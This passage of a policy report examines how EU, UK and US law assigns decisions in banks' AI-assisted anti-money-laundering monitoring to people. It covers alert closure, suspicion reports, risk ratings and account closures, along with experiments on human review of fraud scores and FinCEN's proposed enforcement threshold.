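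bunq (2022) called the ruling a landmark for modern technology. It does give banks more freedom to choose their methods, since a supervisor who objects to an unfamiliar method has to show that it is inadequate. But the ruling is not much of a precedent for models that nobody can explain. The profile came from AI, but its limits were as easy to read as any fixed rule. Nor did the case turn on how many launderers the profile would miss. A student mule who moved a few thousand euros at a time would have fitted it perfectly.

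The central bank, DNB, later found fault with how bunq monitored its customers in practice. Its *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) announced a €2.6 million fine for serious deficiencies between January 2021 and May 2022, a period before the tribunal's ruling. According to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Bunq fined €2.6m in the Netherlands for monitoring breaches*, DNB needed to inspect only four customer files to establish the breaches. bunq objected, and DNB ruled on the objection that October in its 93-page *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025).

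Four files can show that a bank broke the law in those cases, because the duty to monitor applies to every customer, but they are too few to establish how often its system fails. A bank with excellent overall results still needs to be able to explain what it did about any particular customer.

### Rules need justifying too

Banks reply that supervisors ask more of models than they ever asked of rules. Anyone can see why the £5,000 rule in the student's case would fire, but not why the limit is £5,000 rather than £4,000. It may be a vendor's default setting, or someone may have chosen it to match the number of alerts staff could handle that year.

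Rules can also go out of date without anyone noticing. The HKMA argues in its annex that staff need time to turn a new laundering scheme into measurable behaviour and set limits for it, whereas retraining a model can be much faster. That is true only if the bank already has labelled examples of the new scheme for the model to learn from.

If neither rules nor models come with a good justification, supervisors could put more weight on results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that regulators sometimes allow complex models that fall short of the standards for explanation, provided the shortfall is limited and the models perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would also need safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, human oversight and an automatic halt in extreme conditions. Without such flexibility, they note, models that are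 hard to explain tend to get higher risk ratings, which bring stricter demands for explanation.

Their proposal covers financial models in general, but it suits lending better than detecting money laundering, because a bank eventually learns from unpaid loans which of two models predicts better. A bank has no record of the launderers it missed, so it would have to review a sample of the customers it did not flag before it could ask to use an unexplainable model.

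A bank could show its supervisor how many customers named in police orders its system had already flagged, what reviewers found in a random sample from below the alert threshold, and whether the system caught artificial examples of each scheme the bank considers a risk. These tests work for both rules and models, so the examiner could hold both to the same standard. The artificial examples would be the easiest to produce but the weakest evidence.

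The bank should also compare its model with a simpler one, since a complex model is not always more accurate. At Spar Nord, simple logistic regression nearly matched gradient-boosted trees. When the difference is that small, a bank might as well use the model it can explain. The gap was much larger on the artificial data that Shahbazi and colleagues used. Their network model caught 70 percent of the laundering payments, against 36 percent for boosted trees, and a larger share of its flags were correct. But the planted patterns in that data favour a network model, so the advantage at a real bank could be much smaller.

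Supervisors may also find test results easier to use. Judging whether a sample was large enough takes some statistics, but far less specialised knowledge than judging whether an explanation of a network model is faithful. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want authorities to train their staff to understand such explanations, and call this "no trivial task".

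## Which decisions the law reserves for people

Banks in the European Union, Britain and the United States may lawfully let software close alerts, because none of the three requires a person to read every alert. The law is stricter about reports to the authorities and about customers' accounts, but even there it more often makes someone responsible for the process than requires a person to make each decision.

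The most detailed rules are in Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, which will replace much of EU countries' national law on money laundering. Banks must comply from July 10, 2027. Until then, national laws based on an older directive apply.

AMLA is still working out the details. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) covers how banks should keep customer information up to date and monitor transactions. AMLA (2026) also lists a standard format for suspicion reports among its drafts. Comments on the guidelines closed on September 3, and the law firm CMS, in its summary *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, expected the final version by the end of the year.

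The guidelines are supposed to explain the regulation without adding to it. The Electronic Money Association, which represents payment firms, complains in its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) that part of the draft goes further than the law. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch civil-liberties group, makes the same complaint about much more of the draft.

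The table shows who must take each decision by law. Banks often involve people where the law does not require it.

| Decision | European Union, from July 2027 | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the detection criteria | The bank itself, at senior level | Senior managers approve the bank's controls | The board approves the bank's programme |
| Closing an alert | No person required | No person required | No person required |
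| Filing a report | The compliance officer sends it | The nominated officer decides on suspicions that staff pass on | The bank files it, and a named officer oversees compliance |
| Setting a risk rating | The bank itself, with a person involved if the customer's checks change | No person required | No person required |
| Refusing or closing an account | A person must play a meaningful part | Software may decide, but the customer can ask for a person | No general rule |

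### Approving the detection criteria

Under the EU regulation, a bank may not let an outside firm approve the criteria by which it detects suspicious transactions. At least the compliance manager, a member of the management body responsible for compliance, must approve the bank's internal controls. A vendor can suggest the £5,000 limit that flags the student's account, but only the bank can adopt it. According to the regulation's preamble, the final decisions should stay with the bank so that it understands whether its measures reduce its risks.

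This is easy to apply to a rule but harder with a learned model, whose criteria may be spread over hundreds of decision trees. The bank could approve the model's inputs, its training data and the score above which it raises an alert, but the regulation does not specify any of these. It is also unclear whether somebody must approve the criteria again whenever the bank retrains the model, which OCBC did before each weekly test.

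Under AMLA's draft, according to CMS, a bank that materially changes its monitoring logic or methods should follow a documented process for the transition and for validating the change. Routine retraining is presumably not a material change. But the Electronic Money Association points out that the draft uses "materially" in several other places without defining it, and warns that countries may interpret the word differently.

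In Britain, the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require senior managers to approve a firm's policies, controls and procedures. American banking rules require the board to approve the bank's written programme. Neither set of rules singles out the detection criteria for approval, and the American guidance on model risk is not binding.

### Outsourced work and bought software

The EU regulation lists six tasks that a bank may not outsource. One is approving the detection criteria. The others are assessing the risks of the whole business, approving internal policies, deciding a customer's risk profile, deciding to take on a customer or carry out a one-off transaction, and reporting suspicions. As a narrow exception, another regulated company in the same group and country may do the reporting. There is a further exception for some investment funds.

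Reviewing alerts is not on the list, so outsourcing firms can keep doing it. The bank must notify its supervisor before the work starts and remains fully liable for the firm's mistakes. The bank must also be able to show that it understands the firm's methods and the reasons for them.

The list requires the bank to carry out these six tasks itself, but it does not require people to do them. According to the preamble, a bank that buys software and carries out the task itself has not outsourced it. So a bank may buy a vendor's model and use it to calculate a customer's risk profile, though it may not let the vendor decide the profile.

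The same AI agent could therefore fall under different rules. If Bretton's agents review a bank's alerts as part of the managed service it sells, the bank has outsourced the work and must notify its supervisor. If the bank licenses similar agents and runs them itself, it has probably only bought software and need not notify its supervisor. AMLA has until July 10, 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply, to publish guidelines on outsourcing, so banks may have to sign contracts before they know exactly which arrangements count as outsourcing.

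### Closing an alert

At the 2017 ratio of one report for every 25 alerts, banks close about 96 percent of alerts without filing a report. Decisions to close an alert are also the ones the law regulates least. The EU regulation requires banks to monitor transactions to find those that need a more thorough assessment, but it does not require a person to do the sorting. The ACAMS survey showed that banks already used software for some of this sorting in 2010.

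Under AMLA's draft, as CMS summarises it, a bank should close alerts automatically only if automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk. This safeguard works only if the analysis is right. If a model wrongly gives the student's alert a low score, the alert also becomes eligible for automatic closure. Banks should also test their monitoring regularly under the draft, which could include reading samples of the closed alerts.

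A bank can break the law even if nobody read the alert. It must report when it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, and according to the regulation's preamble, it should consider what it ought to have known as well as what it knew. If the bank's own system had flagged the student's twelve payments, the bank could hardly claim it had no way of knowing about them.

The regulation also requires banks to record every assessment of a possible suspicion, including those that do not lead to a report, and to keep the record for five years after the customer leaves. American banks have no such duty, as FinCEN confirmed in October 2025. It is unclear whether the European duty covers alerts that software closes at the first stage, because it applies to the more thorough assessment, which those alerts may never have reached. If it doesn't, the alerts that received the least human attention could also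 have the thinnest records. AMLA's draft would reduce this problem, because banks would be expected to properly document all monitoring, whether people or software do it.

### Deciding to file a report

In the EU, the compliance officer will be responsible for reporting suspicions and must send the reports to the financial intelligence unit. The regulation requires banks to protect the officer from retaliation and commercial pressure. A bank that removes its compliance officer must tell the supervisor whether the removal had to do with the officer's duties. These protections make sense only for a person, who may have to report a customer the bank would prefer to keep.

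But the regulation does not require the officer to consider each case. Its rule on human intervention covers decisions about accounts and checks on customers, but not reports. A bank could argue that software may select, write and submit reports as long as the officer has approved the process and answers for the results.

One officer at a large bank could not decide every case. The large American banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed an average of about 34,000 reports each in 2017, or 135 every working day. An officer who spent eight hours a day only on these reports would have about three and a half minutes for each, and no time for the alerts that did not lead to one.

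Britain comes closest to reserving the decision for a particular person. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff who suspect laundering must tell the bank's nominated officer. The officer must then report, as soon as practicable, any laundering that they know of, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect. Failing to do so is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The 2017 regulations also require the officer to use the information available to the firm to decide whether each suspicion that staff pass on justifies a report.

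These British duties begin when a member of staff passes on a suspicion. If software both raises and closes an alert, no member of staff has a suspicion to pass on and the nominated officer has nothing to consider. The firm can still be at fault for poor controls, but a bank that automates the early stages reduces the number of cases for which any individual is responsible.

Under American law, reporting is the bank's duty, and no rule requires a person to approve each report. The bank must, however, name at least one individual to coordinate and monitor day-to-day compliance. FinCEN (2026) explains that, under a law passed at the end of 2020, the duty to run the programme must also "remain the responsibility of, and be performed by, persons in the United States" whom regulators can reach and supervise. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would therefore require the compliance officer to be located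 in the United States.

That law concerns access and oversight, not automation. In American law, a "person" can be a company, so a bank in Ohio that uses software to sort its alerts is still performing the duty itself. But the law does not specify whether an analyst in another country may review alerts for an American bank, or at what point such work becomes part of running the programme.

In Singapore and Hong Kong, anyone who knows of or suspects laundering must report it, including a bank's employees. Employees in Hong Kong can do this by telling the person their employer has appointed. Australia places the duty on the business, which must also have a compliance officer who is a fit and proper person and who lives in Australia if the business operates there. These duties show who has to answer for a missed report, but not whether a bank may file a report that nobody has read.

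All these laws are written in terms of suspicion, and software does not suspect anybody in the ordinary sense. But in most of these countries a bank must also report if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, and its records can contain such grounds before anyone has looked at them. A bank could rely on this to defend fully automatic reports, although a supervisor might reply that somebody should first have checked whether the grounds were reasonable.

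So far, banks and developers seem to keep people in this decision by choice, as at OCBC and in the drafting system that Naik and colleagues designed.

### Setting a customer's risk rating

A bank rates each customer's risk of money laundering and checks the riskier ones more closely. The EU regulation requires the bank to base the extent of these checks on an individual analysis of the customer. Software may help set the rating, but an automated decision to increase or reduce the checks on a customer needs "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision".

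In practice this rule will cover most changes of rating, including reductions, because a high rating brings stricter checks. A bank must update a high-risk customer's information at least once a year, but has up to five years for other customers. Software alone therefore may not relax the checks on the car dealer, even if his deposits have been steady.

This could take a lot of work. One bank in the HKMA's case studies used a model that moved 42 percent of customers from medium to high risk. If the same share of a European bank's 100,000 medium-risk customers moved to high risk, the bank would have 42,000 decisions to make. At ten minutes each, they would take 7,000 hours, about a year's work for four people. One manager could approve them all in an afternoon but could hardly ensure that each was accurate.

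The regulation does not define "meaningful" or specify whether the person must act before the decision takes effect or may correct it later. AMLA's draft could have settled both points, but Privacy First complains that its section on automated systems does not mention that human intervention has to be meaningful. According to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026), the draft calls for human oversight of advanced tools where appropriate, which leaves much to the bank's judgment.

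The regulation also restricts software that produces decisions to data that the bank obtained under the rules on customer due diligence, the checks that banks make on their customers. These rules include monitoring transactions, so payment histories should qualify. Device identifiers, which the Wolfsberg Group wants banks to use, may also qualify, since AMLA's draft treats a change in a customer's internet address or device location as a possible reason to review the customer. Privacy First objects that such changes are weak evidence of crime, because people connect from cafés and workplaces and hide their location for good reasons.

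It is less clear that the regulation allows the use of police orders and earlier suspicion reports, because banks receive or produce them under other rules. OCBC's model counts both, but a European bank might have to leave them out of any automated score that affects a customer's account or checks, even though they help to identify launderers who reoffend. The regulation does not specify whether the limit also covers training labels, which often come from the same reports and orders.

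British and American rules also require banks to assess their customers' risk, but leave them free to do it with software.

### Refusing or closing an account

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if these have legal or similarly significant effects. One exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The new anti-money-laundering regulation authorises such decisions on condition that a person plays a meaningful part in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or about a one-off transaction for someone who is not a regular customer.

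A bank cannot avoid these rules just by having an employee confirm every score. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a money-laundering risk score that a bank buys from a vendor and nearly always follows.

Sometimes the employee will have little to decide, because a bank that cannot complete its checks on a customer must refuse the account or end the relationship, and consider filing a report. The employee can still check whether the bank really was unable to complete them. If the student sent the missing document to the wrong address, a person might notice, while software would only record that it had not arrived. Privacy First wants the guidelines to limit closures for missing information to customers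 who could provide it and refuse.

Both the EU regulation and British law require senior managers to approve a relationship with a politically exposed person.

The human-intervention rule does not mention a regular customer's individual payments. A bank that suspects a payment must hold it until it has filed a report and followed any instructions it receives. If it hears nothing for three working days, it may go ahead after assessing the risks. Software could therefore stop the student's transfer abroad without anyone at the bank looking at it.

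EU rules require instant payments to arrive within ten seconds, which would leave no time for a person to review them first. The Electronic Money Association says that most payment firms monitor payments afterwards, so that investigating alerts does not delay honest customers. It worries that AMLA's draft could oblige any firm technically able to stop a payment to check it beforehand. Such a requirement would leave more decisions to software.

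AMLA's draft would also let a bank temporarily suspend or restrict a customer's transactions when the bank cannot get up-to-date information. The Electronic Money Association notes that the draft sets no limit on how long this may last, and fears prolonged restrictions. If a bank blocks a customer's payments for two months, the customer loses most of the use of the account, but the bank could argue that no person had to be involved because it has not formally ended the relationship. The customer might still rely on the general data-protection rule, since a frozen account can affect somebody as much as a closed one.

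The regulation has stricter rules for information that banks share with each other. Banks may form partnerships to exchange information about higher-risk customers, but may share AI output only if people have adequately overseen the process. A bank that receives such information must assess it before using it in a decision about a customer. According to the preamble, nobody should lose access to basic financial services because of information from another bank.

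British law now allows more automation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms make most significant decisions about people automatically, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Firms must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. So in Britain the customer has to ask for a person to be involved, whereas EU law will require it from July 2027 even if the customer does not ask. This matters for people who do not know their rights or who give up and go to another bank.

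### The customer's right to an explanation

From July 2027, customers in the EU will be able to obtain an explanation of a decision that resulted from an automated process and challenge that decision. Suppose a bank closes the account of the student who collected £9,000 from friends for a holiday villa. If the bank explains that it could not establish why the money went abroad, the student can produce the rental contract. The bank might then restore the account and correct the label before training its next model.

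The regulation makes an exception for suspicion reports. A bank may not disclose that it has filed one, or even that it has assessed a customer's transactions for possible laundering. According to the preamble, disclosure could harm the investigation and damage the reputation of people who may have done nothing wrong. The risk to reputation does not explain why the bank may not tell the customer in private, so the case for secrecy towards the customer rests mainly on the risk to the investigation.

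The ban on disclosure is broader than the exception. An account closure is not a report, so the customer should be entitled to an explanation. But if the bank closed the account because of what it found while assessing the customer's transactions, it cannot give the real reason without revealing the assessment. It will probably give a general reason, such as missing information or its own policies. The customer cannot tell whether that reason is complete, and may challenge the wrong point.

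Customers still have an indirect route under data-protection law. They can ask the national data-protection authority to check whether a bank has handled their data lawfully, and they can go to court. According to the preamble, the authority may tell them that it has made the necessary checks and whether the processing was lawful, but it would not have to reveal whether a report exists. A finding that the processing was lawful would not show that the bank's suspicion was reasonable.

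Privacy First wants much more than this. It argues that automated systems for detecting this kind of crime are currently prohibited, because nobody has shown that they work and the organisations using them are not ready. That is hard to reconcile with a regulation that expressly permits automated decisions. Its more practical fallback proposal is an independent body, such as an ombudsman, that would take complaints, see the confidential files and have the power to intervene. That body could examine the suspicion without telling the customer about it.

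The right to an explanation is a condition for using automated processes, so it does not cover a customer whose account an employee closed without any software. That customer can still use the general right to see personal data, subject to the same restrictions on suspicion reports. A bank has little reason to exploit this gap, because avoiding software would cost far more than writing explanations, but it may dispute whether the software or the employee made the decision.

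American federal law gives customers no general right to know why a bank closed their account, and the five agencies' statement of September 2026 did not create one.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, including human oversight, good data and automatic logs, on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Monitoring for money laundering is not on its list of such uses. The list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, except software that detects financial fraud. The only essential private services it names are credit and life and health insurance, so closing a bank account is not listed either.

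The list also includes certain systems that police forces use, or that others use on their behalf. A bank that monitors customers to meet its own legal duty is not normally acting on behalf of the police. The Act's preamble excludes financial intelligence units from this category when they analyse reports as an administrative task.

A bank's monitoring model is therefore probably not high-risk under the Act. That could change if the bank used the same score to decide on loans, but the money-laundering regulation forbids it to use the data for commercial purposes. The European Commission can also add uses to the list of high-risk uses. An amendment postponed the duties for uses already listed until December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

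The Act has its own right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on the listed high-risk uses. A customer whom a bank flags for laundering will usually have to rely on the money-laundering regulation and data-protection law instead.

One of the Act's bans may matter more to banks than its high-risk list. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited software that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It still allows software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The Commission's 2025 guidelines indicate that the ban can apply to private firms with a legal duty to assess such risks, and mention banks' money-laundering checks as an example.

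A model that flags the student because of payments from eleven strangers and a transfer abroad relies on account activity. It would be much closer to the ban if it gave a customer a high score mainly for being young, foreign and new to the bank, particularly if the bank acted on the score before anyone looked at the payments.

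## Whether human review works and who is held responsible

Banks usually have a person review the software's output, even where the law does not require it, because they assume the person will catch its mistakes. Experiments with fraud analysts only partly support that assumption. No comparable published experiment seems to have tested money-laundering investigators.

Human review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more of the software's mistakes than they add. In an invented example, software recommends closing or escalating 1,000 alerts and gets 900 right. A reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 mistakes but overturns 5 percent of the correct recommendations, which adds 45 new mistakes. The bank ends up with five more errors than if it had followed the software. Counting only the mistakes that reviewers catch would miss the ones they add. A good test has to compare the same kind of decision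 made with and without the software's advice.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional fraud analysts review real purchases from a large online merchant. The analysts saw only the transaction data for some purchases, the data and the model's fraud score for others, and the data, the score and an explanation of the score for the rest. Each explanation came from one of three feature-attribution methods, including SHAP.

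The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data. The score made them faster but much less accurate. Adding an explanation recovered part of the lost accuracy.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) suspected that differences between the test and the analysts' normal work had caused the result. They recruited the same analysts for a redesigned test, using purchases the analysts had not seen before.

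| | 2021 experiment | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or reject | Approve, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
| Purchases per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Main measure of quality | Share of correct decisions | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Effect of showing the score | Faster, much less accurate | Faster and better decisions |
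| Effect of adding an explanation | Some accuracy recovered | No measurable benefit |

The share of fraud in the 2021 test may explain some of the difference. A fraud score reflects the usual mix of purchases, but the researchers had added so many frauds that a purchase with a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent in ordinary work would have had a 39 percent chance in the test. Unless they also adjusted the scores, an analyst who trusted a low score would have approved too many frauds.

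In the later experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured mistakes in money, weighting each one by the value of the purchase and by its likely consequences, such as losing a customer. An analyst who wrongly rejects ten $20 purchases makes more mistakes than one who approves a single $2,000 fraud, but the merchant would much rather have the first analyst.

The analysts also saw some random or irrelevant explanations as a placebo, which makes the lack of benefit from real explanations more convincing. But if analysts get about 85 percent of decisions right, a test with 500 purchases per condition could easily miss an improvement of three or four percentage points. The results also come from only three analysts, who may not be typical.

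The 2022 experiment deserves more weight because it is closer to real work. It suggests that a good score can help an experienced reviewer, but explaining the score may add little. A bank could still need the explanation for its supervisor.

### What carries over to laundering alerts

The merchant's software automatically approved 82.1 percent of purchases and rejected 3.2 percent. The analysts mostly reviewed the cases in between, where the model was unsure. But money-laundering analysts usually see the customers with the highest scores. At OCBC, every customer in the queue ranks in the top half percent of the cases that the model scored that week, so an analyst knows the score is very high before opening the file. That could influence the analyst more than scores influenced the fraud analysts.

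Fraud decisions are also easier for researchers to check than laundering decisions, because the owner of a stolen card disputes the payment, while in laundering cases the investigator's verdict is often the only answer. OCBC's 89 percent yield could therefore partly reflect analysts agreeing too readily with the model.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and often no knowledge of it. Three tested experts on work like their own and found much weaker evidence. The four studies that found none also tested experts on work that suited them.

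This is mildly reassuring, since money-laundering analysts are experts doing their own job. But the survey suggests that much of the bias comes from reviewers who have no reason to check carefully. Analysts may not have much reason to check carefully either if they have long queues and almost never learn that a closed alert involved a launderer.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people who corrected labels suggested by AI, found that participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors such as age. Two analysts with the same training might therefore treat the same recommendation quite differently. The study also describes the risk of a cycle in which corrected labels train later AI systems, which then influence the next reviewers. Banks create the same cycle when they train models on analysts' verdicts.

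The closest thing to a test of human review by anti-money-laundering staff is an exercise in which six investigators rated draft reports. Naik and colleagues did not measure how many planted errors the investigators found or whether the investigators' reports improved, though they cite studies in which collaboration between people and AI improved decisions.

Reviewers' ratings of a tool are a poor substitute for measuring how well they work with it. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research in which people's opinions of an explanation did not predict their performance with it, and other work in which explanations led people to trust biased models. A fluent draft could mislead a compliance officer in the same way. An investigator might like the draft and still miss that it leaves out the student's message about a holiday villa.

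### A limit set by the number of staff

Reviewers cannot catch cases that never reach them. The authorities penalised U.S. Bank in 2018 because it had capped its alerts to match the number of investigators it had, and had stopped the tests that showed what it was missing.

The bank filed about one report for every 11 suppressed alerts that it later reviewed, compared with one for every 25 alerts at large American banks in 2017. The figures come from different periods and systems, but they suggest that the bank was suppressing alerts at least as useful as those that staff at other banks were reviewing.

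A model that ranks customers can have the same fault, though less obviously, because staffing decides how many of the ranked cases are reviewed, as it does at OCBC. Every bank has limited staff, and a ranking at least puts the most suspicious customers first. U.S. Bank's mistake was to stop looking for missed cases after it had learned what it was missing.

A very high yield can be a sign that the review limit is too low. If 89 of the top 100 customers are mules, the 101st is unlikely to be much safer than the 100th. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the yield for the lowest-ranked cases that analysts reviewed, which would help show whether more staff would find many more mules. The bank would have a strong case for hiring if seven of the last ten customers reviewed each week were mules, but the limit would be much easier to defend if the rate were one in 50. OCBC may catch some of the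 remaining mules in other ways.

U.S. Bank's software worked as the bank had configured it, so the case does not show how the authorities would treat an unintended error by a machine-learning model. Recent American penalties also reveal little about this, since enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 concentrated on wilful misconduct, particularly by repeat offenders, according to Morrison Foerster. In August, FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on the broker UBS Financial Services for wilful violations, after an earlier penalty of $14.5 million. In July, New York's financial regulator obtained $50 million from Swedbank for withholding information during an investigation, not for its anti-laundering controls.

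### When another firm does the work

Suppose a bank pays an outsourcing firm to review its alerts, and the firm's analyst follows a vendor's recommendation and closes the alert on the student mule. The supervisor will normally pursue the bank, because the bank still has the legal duty to monitor its customers. Otherwise a bank could escape its duty by paying someone else to do it, and supervisors would have to pursue firms they may have no power to examine.

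The bank can then try to recover its losses from the outsourcer or the vendor, but whether it succeeds depends on the contract. A wrong recommendation is not necessarily a breach. For example, a vendor that promised working software but not that it would catch a certain share of launderers may owe nothing. The bank will probably also have chosen the threshold, supplied the customer data and approved the outsourcer's instructions, any of which could have caused the mistake. To show whose mistake it was, the bank would need records of the score, the evidence the analyst saw and the reason for closing the alert.

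American regulators look at what the bank knew or should have known. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal on anti-money-laundering programmes lists ways a bank might learn that its controls are failing, including independent tests, examiners' comments, growing backlogs and problems that its staff report. Its examples of failure include monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions, and it does not exempt systems that the bank has bought. The bank therefore has good reason to make sure it is told if a contractor's analysts notice that the software keeps missing a type of payment.

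Individuals can also be held responsible. FinCEN's proposal would make the compliance officer responsible for establishing and implementing the programme. SIFMA (2026), the trade association for American securities firms, wants the officer to be responsible for overseeing it instead. It argues that the business units that deal with customers are responsible for the risk, while compliance officers set the requirements. If a sales team ignored an alert about a valuable client, SIFMA's wording would make it easier for the compliance officer to argue that the sales team was at fault. In Britain, the nominated officer can face prison for failing to report.

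### FinCEN's higher bar for enforcement

The April proposal would change which failures can lead to a penalty for a bank. FinCEN distinguishes between establishing a programme and maintaining it. To establish one, a bank must design suitable policies, assess its risks, arrange independent testing and training, and appoint the compliance officer. To maintain it, the bank must carry out that design "in all material respects".

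Under the proposed rule, regulators could act much as they do now against a bank that has not properly established its programme. Once a bank has done so, they could take enforcement action or significant supervisory action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it. A significant supervisory action is a formal written finding that calls for substantial changes at the bank. Examiners could still comment informally on smaller problems. FinCEN's one-page summary describes the cases in which regulators could still act as "the most serious deficiencies", which sounds narrower than the proposed rule, because a failure can be significant without being among the most serious.

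The limit does not affect criminal liability. As worded, it also covers only actions based on the programme rule, so it does not appear to protect a bank that breaks the separate duty to report suspicious activity.

U.S. Bank would probably not have escaped a penalty under this standard. FinCEN's examples of a failure to implement include controls that a bank carries out inconsistently because it lacks the resources, and FinCEN says a bank that ignores warnings of such problems risks a penalty. U.S. Bank had warnings from its test results and from employees who wanted to lower the thresholds.

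A learned model's failure to detect laundering is harder to classify as a fault of design or of implementation. If the bank's risk assessment never considered laundering through used-car dealers, for example, the programme may be badly designed, and the higher bar would not apply. If the bank identified the risk but its model missed it, the fault looks more like one of implementation, and regulators would have to show that it was significant or systemic. The classification can also change. FinCEN says a programme may no longer count as properly established if the bank does not update it after a significant change in its risks, so a bank whose customers have changed a great deal since it trained its model could lose the protection of the higher bar.

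FinCEN's proposal would also count some uses of AI in a bank's favour. Before taking action, or when reviewing another regulator's plans, FinCEN's director would consider several factors, including whether the bank has given the authorities highly useful information or done innovative work with "demonstrable outputs" that show its programme is effective. The proposal's examples include effective use of AI and federated learning, which lets several institutions train a model together without pooling their customers' data.

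Buying an AI system would not be enough to earn this credit, and even a successful system would not guarantee leniency. The bank's size and the risks of its customers also count, so a small bank with few risky customers should not be penalized for having few results to show. But a bank can produce alerts and reports much more easily than evidence of how much laundering it has missed, so the director might reward a system for producing many of them rather than for being accurate.

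FinCEN's promise not to penalise responsible experiments merely for using new technology appears in the explanation accompanying the proposed rule, not in the rule itself. SIFMA wants the rule to say that firms will not face action for responsibly experimenting, even if the results are unexpected. This would go further than FinCEN's promise, under which a bank that replaced its detection rules with a poor model could still be penalised for missing a great deal of laundering, though not for choosing a model. SIFMA's wording would let the bank argue that the experiment itself protected it.

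Under the proposal, the regulators of national banks, many state banks and credit unions would also normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice before taking a significant supervisory action, and consider its views. They could give less notice if a bank's condition required it, and they would not have to follow FinCEN's advice.

### The Federal Reserve's version

On July 7, the Federal Reserve (2026) published a similar proposal for the banks it supervises, with the same threshold of significant or systemic failure. PwC's *Fed AML overhaul and SEC regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that the proposal also contains the assurance that responsible innovation will not add to enforcement risk.

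The Federal Reserve left out the requirement to notify and consult FinCEN, but asked for comments on whether to add it. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026) calls the omission a significant departure from the Treasury's aim of uniform supervision. Two banks with the same faulty model could get different treatment if FinCEN reviewed the planned action against only one of them.

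The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by six votes to one, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The dissenter, Michael Barr, objected in *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs* (2026) to a "new, undefined standard" for enforcement and for the formal notices that tell banks to fix a problem. He feared the standard could make it harder for the Federal Reserve to establish whether banks comply. The Federal Reserve also asked whether banks need a clearer definition.

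### Disputes over the threshold

Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, supports a greater focus on serious risks but calls the enforcement limit perhaps the most concerning part of FinCEN's proposal. It worries about banks whose programmes look good on paper while staff close alerts too quickly, ignore warning signs or leave customers' risk ratings out of date. It also warns that banks could use AI to justify cutting staff or weakening human review.

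FinCEN anticipated part of this objection in its April proposal. It said that it does not intend to allow "paper programs" and that examiners would check whether a bank actually spends its resources as planned. It gave the example of a bank that keeps treating a new type of customer as low-risk after its own tests show that those customers are high-risk. FinCEN would consider that programme badly designed, so the higher bar would not protect the bank. This answers the objection when a bank has run the test. A bank that seldom tests its model below the alert threshold will have fewer warnings to ignore, though regulators could still argue that its testing was inadequate.

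Transparency International wants FinCEN to define a significant failure as one that materially weakens a bank's ability to find or report crime, even if it affects only one high-risk part of the business. SIFMA proposes a much narrower definition for securities firms, under which a failure would have to be widespread within at least one part of the programme and also materially weaken the firm's overall ability to deal with its main risks. Firms that regularly find and fix their own gaps would get the benefit of the doubt.

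A model might work well for ordinary customers but miss most laundering by wealthy private clients. Transparency International would call this significant. Under SIFMA's definition, the institution could reply that its overall ability was sound because private clients are a small part of its business. Machine learning makes this dispute more likely, since a model can do well on average but badly for one group.

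The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a national-security think tank, argues that sophisticated criminals need only one gap at one bank, so a rule aimed at systemic failures may miss the cases that matter most. It cites a Chinese network that allegedly used fake companies to move $92 million through branches of three large banks in North Carolina. It proposes that missing a transaction by a sanctioned person, or one that fits a known pattern of priority crime, should be enough for a supervisory finding.

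This would close the gap, but it could also bring back much of the pressure to report everything, because even an excellent model will miss some payments that match known patterns. A better rule might let regulators act when a bank has no reasonable way to detect a known scheme, rather than whenever it misses a single case. The foundation proposes something close to this elsewhere in its comment, asking examiners to consider whether the bank designed its controls to recognise the type of crime.

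The foundation supports a larger role for FinCEN, but only if it has enough staff. It cites a report that the agency lost 11 percent of its workforce in the previous year. If an understaffed FinCEN has to review other regulators' cases, it could delay action or give advice without much scrutiny.

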